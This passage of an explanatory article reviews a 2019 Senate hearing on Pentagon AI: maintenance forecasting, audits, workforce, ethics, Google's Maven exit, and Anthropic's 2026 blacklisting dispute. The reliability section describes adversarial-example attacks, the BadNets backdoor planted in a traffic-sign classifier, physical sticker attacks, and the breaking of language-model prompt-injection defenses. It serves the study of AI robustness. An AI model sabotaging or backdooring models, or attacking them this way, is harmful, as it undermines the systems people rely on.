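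The DoD Office of Inspector General later planned to audit whether predictive maintenance was meeting its goals for cost and availability. During planning, it found that the services had not fully implemented the practice, so it examined their progress instead. When the results came out in June 2022, DefenseScoop's *Watchdog* reported that the department had not fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system, 20 years after issuing its first policy on the subject.

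That December, GAO similarly found that the services had pilot projects but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Officials could point to successes, including predictions that might have prevented accidents with Apache helicopters and F/A-18 jets, but they generally had no metrics for judging the results.

Some obstacles had little to do with algorithms. The services were only beginning to let units order a part before the old one broke, and forecasting a failure is of little use to a unit that cannot order the replacement early. Commercial airlines had made more progress with predictive maintenance. One told GAO that more than 95 percent of its maintenance alerts were valid, and another company estimated that predictive maintenance had cut disruptions by 30 to 50 percent. These are the companies' own figures, but they suggest that the technique can work where an organization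 is set up to act on the forecasts.

By January 2026 the services had carried out nine of GAO's 16 recommendations. Each service had put someone in charge of predictive maintenance, and the Navy had adopted metrics and a dashboard to report them. The Army, which was providing the first H-60s for the JAIC's project, and the Air Force, which flies the E-3 and C-5, still had not given GAO plans with measurable goals. GAO therefore lacked the evidence, nearly seven years after the hearing, to say whether either service as a whole had achieved savings like those Brown projected.

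### The audit

Ernst's question about a clean audit raised similar difficulties. Shanahan had been hopeful, but Highnam was doubtful and explained why in a written answer. He wrote that an auditor has to know the department's contracting regulations as well as the accounting rules, and must understand the organization well enough to see how they apply. Even the tools for spotting fraud took years of training and experience to use.

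He recommended automating repetitive tasks first. The same software could record how employees handled unusual cases, which would provide data to test whether AI could do more. It would also have to connect databases that did not work together. DARPA had discussed this with the department's finance and information systems agencies and planned another meeting. Highnam warned that commercial products would probably need changes to suit the department's size and unusual budget rules. Brown wrote that DIU did not focus on this kind of office work.

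Shanahan told Peters that the comptroller and the chief management officer were already bringing financial and operational data into one repository, soon to be called Advana. It included detailed costs for activities that made up 75 percent of the department's unclassified budget.

The department failed its first full audit in 2018 and the next six, through fiscal 2024. Congress has given it until the end of 2028 to pass. AI may have sped up parts of the work, but the failures support Highnam's view that better tools would not be enough.

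### Recruiting and keeping specialists

All of these plans needed skilled people, whom the department had trouble attracting. Shanahan told Shaheen that when he asked the services for AI talent, there was "just not enough to go around." Brown thought the department would probably never attract all the specialists it wanted, and he saw contracts with commercial companies as another way to use their ideas. Such contracts could supply technology, but Maven's experience with contracting had shown that the department would still need its own experts to choose and manage it.

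Peters asked in writing whether the JAIC needed special powers over hiring and pay. Shanahan replied that an existing personnel system for cyber specialists allowed more competitive salaries but did not solve everything. He asked Congress for relief from the federal pay cap, then $166,500. He also wanted to offer retention bonuses to employees who moved between jobs inside the department, because the rules allowed such bonuses only for people who would otherwise leave the government. These requests were among the most specific from any witness, and they would have helped the JAIC directly. But a bonus for moving within the department would not have increased the department's total number of specialists.

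Heinrich was more interested in the long term and asked whether the department prioritized computer science in recruitment. Shanahan replied that there was "more work to do." Heinrich then proposed making computer science a core competency of the military, with its own career tracks and specialties. Shanahan called himself "the strongest possible proponent" of having the services consider how to include AI skills among their core competencies. This was less than a full endorsement, because the law leaves training to the services and he could not make them act. When Heinrich suggested putting one person in charge of recruiting scientists and engineers, Shanahan again deferred to the services.

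Congress took up much of Heinrich's idea that December. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 made it the department's policy to maintain digital expertise and software development as core competencies of its military and civilian workforces. The act let the services decide whether to create new career tracks, and it separately required a strategy for educating service members about AI.

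In December 2023, more than four years after the hearing, Congress's auditors reported that the department still had not formally defined its AI workforce or identified everyone in it. The department therefore did not know how many AI specialists it had and could not reliably forecast how many more it would need.

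## Reliability, ethics and Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

Highnam told the senators that machine learning was brittle, meaning that a trained system can fail unexpectedly when its input differs slightly from what it has learned. He illustrated this with pictures of a panda and a stop sign. Because of this brittleness, better data and more specialists would not have made the department's algorithms fully reliable. The problem also affected the discussion of ethics, because a commander who does not know how a weapon's software might fail cannot be sure of using the weapon lawfully.

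### The panda and the stop sign

Highnam's first example was a pair of panda photographs that look identical to a person. An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, recognized the panda in one but labeled the other a gibbon. The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the pictures, gives the classifier's confidence as 57.7 percent for "panda" and 99.3 percent for "gibbon."

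The difference between the photographs, which Highnam described as "noise," was deliberate. For every value in the image, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether a slight increase or decrease would mislead the classifier more, then changed the value in that direction. Each change was about the smallest that an ordinary digital image can record.

A simple classifier shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies each of an image's *n* values by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If the weights have an average size of *m*, and an attacker shifts every value by ε in the most damaging direction, the score changes by ε × *m* × *n*. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. With weights averaging 0.01, shifting each value by only 0.007 would move the score by more than 10, which could easily change the label. Random noise of the same size does much less because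 its effects mostly cancel out. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like this classifier to share its weakness.

One defense against such attacks is to train a network on altered images. In a test on handwritten digits, this cut the network's error rate on such images from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent. But when the network was still wrong, its average confidence was 81.4 percent.

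In Highnam's other example, a classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign because of a sticker. He did not name the source, and he called the sticker first white and then yellow. A yellow sticker suggests the *BadNets* experiment by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their network labeled it a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence. But they had sabotaged the network by training it on stop signs that had a yellow square and the wrong label. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3 percent, against 90.0 percent for a network trained normally, so a customer who tested it only on those signs would not have noticed the sabotage.

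In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) fooled a network that nobody had tampered with. They computed a pattern designed to work from many distances and angles, and put it on a stop sign as black and white stickers resembling graffiti. The attack succeeded in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. The network only had to label the sign, but a self-driving car must also find it in the scene.

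If Highnam's picture came from *BadNets*, it showed sabotage rather than brittleness, and an ordinary Post-it would probably not have fooled an honestly trained network. A buyer can reduce the risk of sabotage by controlling who trains a model and on what data, but an honestly trained model can still be brittle. A model can also fail without an attacker. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Porter had told the House that algorithms trained on internet images generally did worse on drone or satellite imagery.

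### DARPA's research and its results

DARPA divides AI into three waves. First-wave systems follow rules that people write, as tax software does. Second-wave systems use machine learning to find patterns in large data sets. DARPA hoped to create third-wave systems that could reason in context and explain their conclusions. Highnam thought people would need these abilities in AI before they could trust it as a partner.

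The $2 billion AI Next campaign covered existing programs as well as new ones. Highnam (2019), in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his prepared statement, said that scientists poorly understood how AI fails and that the department needed DARPA to succeed on this before it could deploy the technology widely. Three of the programs he described to the senators dealt directly with trust and reliability:

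- Explainable AI aimed to make systems give accurate reasons for their decisions, so that users would know how far to trust them.
- Machine Common Sense tried to build models that learned about objects, places and other agents as young children do. It also funded a store of everyday knowledge that software would gather partly by reading the web.
- Assured Autonomy developed mathematical checks, simulations and monitoring to keep vehicles within safe limits when their software could learn.

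The Explainable AI program ended in 2021 with a collection of software tools and mixed findings. David Gunning, who had started the program, and his colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained themselves, but that the effort of interpreting explanations could worsen users' performance. Explanations helped most when the system was wrong or the case was unusual.

Assured Autonomy produced ways to contain a neural network's mistakes. In one project, engineers at Collins Aerospace added independent monitors to a network that guided a taxiing aircraft, so that the aircraft could slow down or stop if the network became unreliable. This approach suits a plane on the ground better than a weapon in combat, where stopping may be dangerous.

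The biggest advance in machine common sense came from outside DARPA's program. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference on which people score about the same. GPT-4 learned from huge amounts of text, which makes it second-wave AI by DARPA's definition. Highnam had expected machines to need new methods to acquire common sense, but larger versions of existing methods went much further than the three-wave scheme suggested.

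Robustness improved more slowly. In 2019 DARPA started another program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which built tools for testing defenses against altered inputs. DARPA began transferring the tools to the CDAO in 2024. That year Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported a record result on a standard set of small photographs, but their network labeled only about 74 percent of attacked images correctly. They estimated that human accuracy would level off at around 90 percent.

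Language models have a similar weakness. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against malicious prompts. Most of the defenses had let almost no attacks through in their original tests, but the researchers defeated most of them more than 90 percent of the time. That year DARPA launched the SABER program to assemble a team that would attack the military's own battlefield AI to find its weaknesses.

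### The ethics exchange

Peters asked the witnesses for their biggest ethical concerns about military AI. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee record, Shanahan said that people outside the department worried most about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. He said Maven's algorithms were "light years away" from such weapons and from Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. His own concern was how well algorithms performed. He promised that anything the department fielded would comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and existing policy on autonomous weapons, and be subject to commanders' judgment.

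Shanahan was right about Maven in 2019, when it labeled objects for analysts to examine. But software can raise serious ethical problems even when it is far from fully autonomous. With the later Maven Smart System, a person still decides whether to attack, but may have little time to check the algorithm's output.

Shanahan also told Peters that every Maven algorithm had gone through rigorous testing before use, "as brittle as those algorithms are." He did not describe the tests or say what an algorithm had to achieve to pass. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have been enough. Gu and colleagues' sabotaged network did well on such tests, and the network that Eykholt and colleagues fooled with stickers had scored 91 percent. To find these weaknesses, testers have to attack the system themselves and try it in unfamiliar conditions.

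The department later reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational tests of new weapons to cut its staff from 94 to 46. The office's work extends well beyond AI, but the cut came as the military was adopting AI more quickly.

Highnam answered Peters's question more directly. He worried that developers might unintentionally choose data that made a system recognize some people better than others. He also worried about deploying technology before anyone fully understood how it could fail. He said an aircraft or ground vehicle that could adapt to unexpected conditions would be more useful, but its makers first needed assurance that it would stay within safe limits.

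Peters warned that America's adversaries might not accept the same constraints and that US troops could face autonomous weapons operating under different rules. No witness responded to this, partly because Peters immediately asked whether they were consulting philosophers and ethicists. Shanahan came closest to responding when he later wrote to Heinrich that he saw "no inherent contradiction" between using AI ethically and deterring war. His answer is persuasive where ethics and military effectiveness both require a reliable weapon, but it does not settle what to do if an enemy's machine can act faster than an American can approve a response.

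On philosophers, Highnam said there was "always more to do." He mentioned an ethics panel that former Navy secretary Richard Danzig had led at a DARPA conference the previous week, but did not name any philosophers or ethicists who advised DARPA on its programs.

### Who was responsible

Hirono asked in writing who in the department was responsible for the ethical use of AI. Shanahan replied that responsibility would be "widely shared" among developers, trainers, leaders, users and others. He said the JAIC would help write the policies and work with allies on international norms, while guarding against "unnecessary restrictions" on American AI. He did not name an official or office with final responsibility.

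Sharing responsibility makes sense because a contractor may mislabel training images, a tester may miss a fault, or a commander may use a system for something its designers never intended. If the department had assigned ethics to a single office, everyone else might have treated it as that office's problem. The JAIC also could not have taken full responsibility, since it did not control other offices' projects.

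But if everyone is responsible, Congress has no specific person to question when something goes wrong. Each person may assume that someone else has checked for problems, and it may be unclear who can stop a project. Shanahan's answer would have been stronger if he had combined shared responsibility with a named official who could refuse approval. The department already had a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons.

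### The principles and the weapons directive

Shanahan told both Peters and Hirono that the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, was drafting ethical principles for military AI. The board recommended them in October 2019, after public meetings, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020. They cover several of the concerns raised at the hearing:

| Principle | What it requires |
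|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for AI |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology, and its methods and data are open to audit |
| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life |
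| Governable | People can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways |

Less than a year after the hearing, Esper adopted the principles that Shanahan had promised. But Hirono's question remained unanswered, because the first principle again makes personnel in general responsible. The principles are also department policy rather than law, so a later secretary can change them without Congress's approval.

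The department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was first issued in 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review many fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Some systems are exempt from review, including certain defenses against sudden attacks on bases and ships, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

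The department reissued the directive in January 2023. The new version kept the standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgment, required systems that use AI to follow the 2020 principles, and created a working group to advise the reviewers. The standard is flexible enough for the department to treat a missile defense system differently from a drone that hunts for people. But the directive does not define "appropriate," so how much protection the standard provides depends heavily on the officials who apply it.

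### Google and Project Maven

Peters raised Google's withdrawal from Maven only in writing, asking Shanahan why he thought the company had left. Shanahan replied that Google had been one of many subcontractors, had completed its agreed work and had withdrawn from consideration for more. He put the decision down to "entirely internal factors" and said it would be inappropriate to speculate further.

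More than 3,000 Google employees objected publicly in April 2018, signing a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology." Google initially defended its work, saying that the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only.

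In June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would not renew the Maven contract. According to press accounts, she cited the backlash. Days later, Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The employees had stopped Google's work on Maven, but their letter had demanded a complete break with military technology.

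This complicates Brown's claim that economics, more often than ethics, kept technology companies away from the Pentagon. His best evidence came from DIU, which had received proposals from more than 800 companies in 42 states and the District of Columbia. He wrote that most AI companies were "willing and enthusiastic partners." But companies that refused on principle would not have sent proposals, so DIU's figures could not show how many there were.

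Shanahan acknowledged in his written answer that employees of AI companies might have "ethical concerns about engaging in national security work" and noted that most of these companies did not depend on the department for much of their business. The two explanations are compatible, since slow contracts and uncertain revenue could discourage a startup that had no moral objection, while Google could afford to lose a defense contract to satisfy its employees. Brown may therefore have been right about most companies but missed why Google, one of the most capable, stayed away.

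Both men thought better communication would help. Shanahan wanted the department to explain that AI could protect troops and reduce civilian casualties. That might have reassured people who misunderstood Maven, but the Google employees who signed the letter objected to their company taking part in war at all.

### Companies' limits on military use

Google later changed its position. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. That July the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In December it chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform for military and civilian staff.

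Anthropic wanted to keep working with the military but refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. After months of failed negotiations, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, which shut it out of military contracts. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

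The department had treated Google differently. In 2019 Shanahan wrote that he wanted partners who would support "the full range of DOD missions," but that every company had an "inherent right" to decide whether and how to work with the department. Under that approach, the department could have bought from another company. Hegseth went further and penalized a company for the limits it set.

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of the laws, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do any business with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld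 the designation under the other law by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Both sides based part of their argument on reliability. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough to be used safely in autonomous weapons. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court to review the case.
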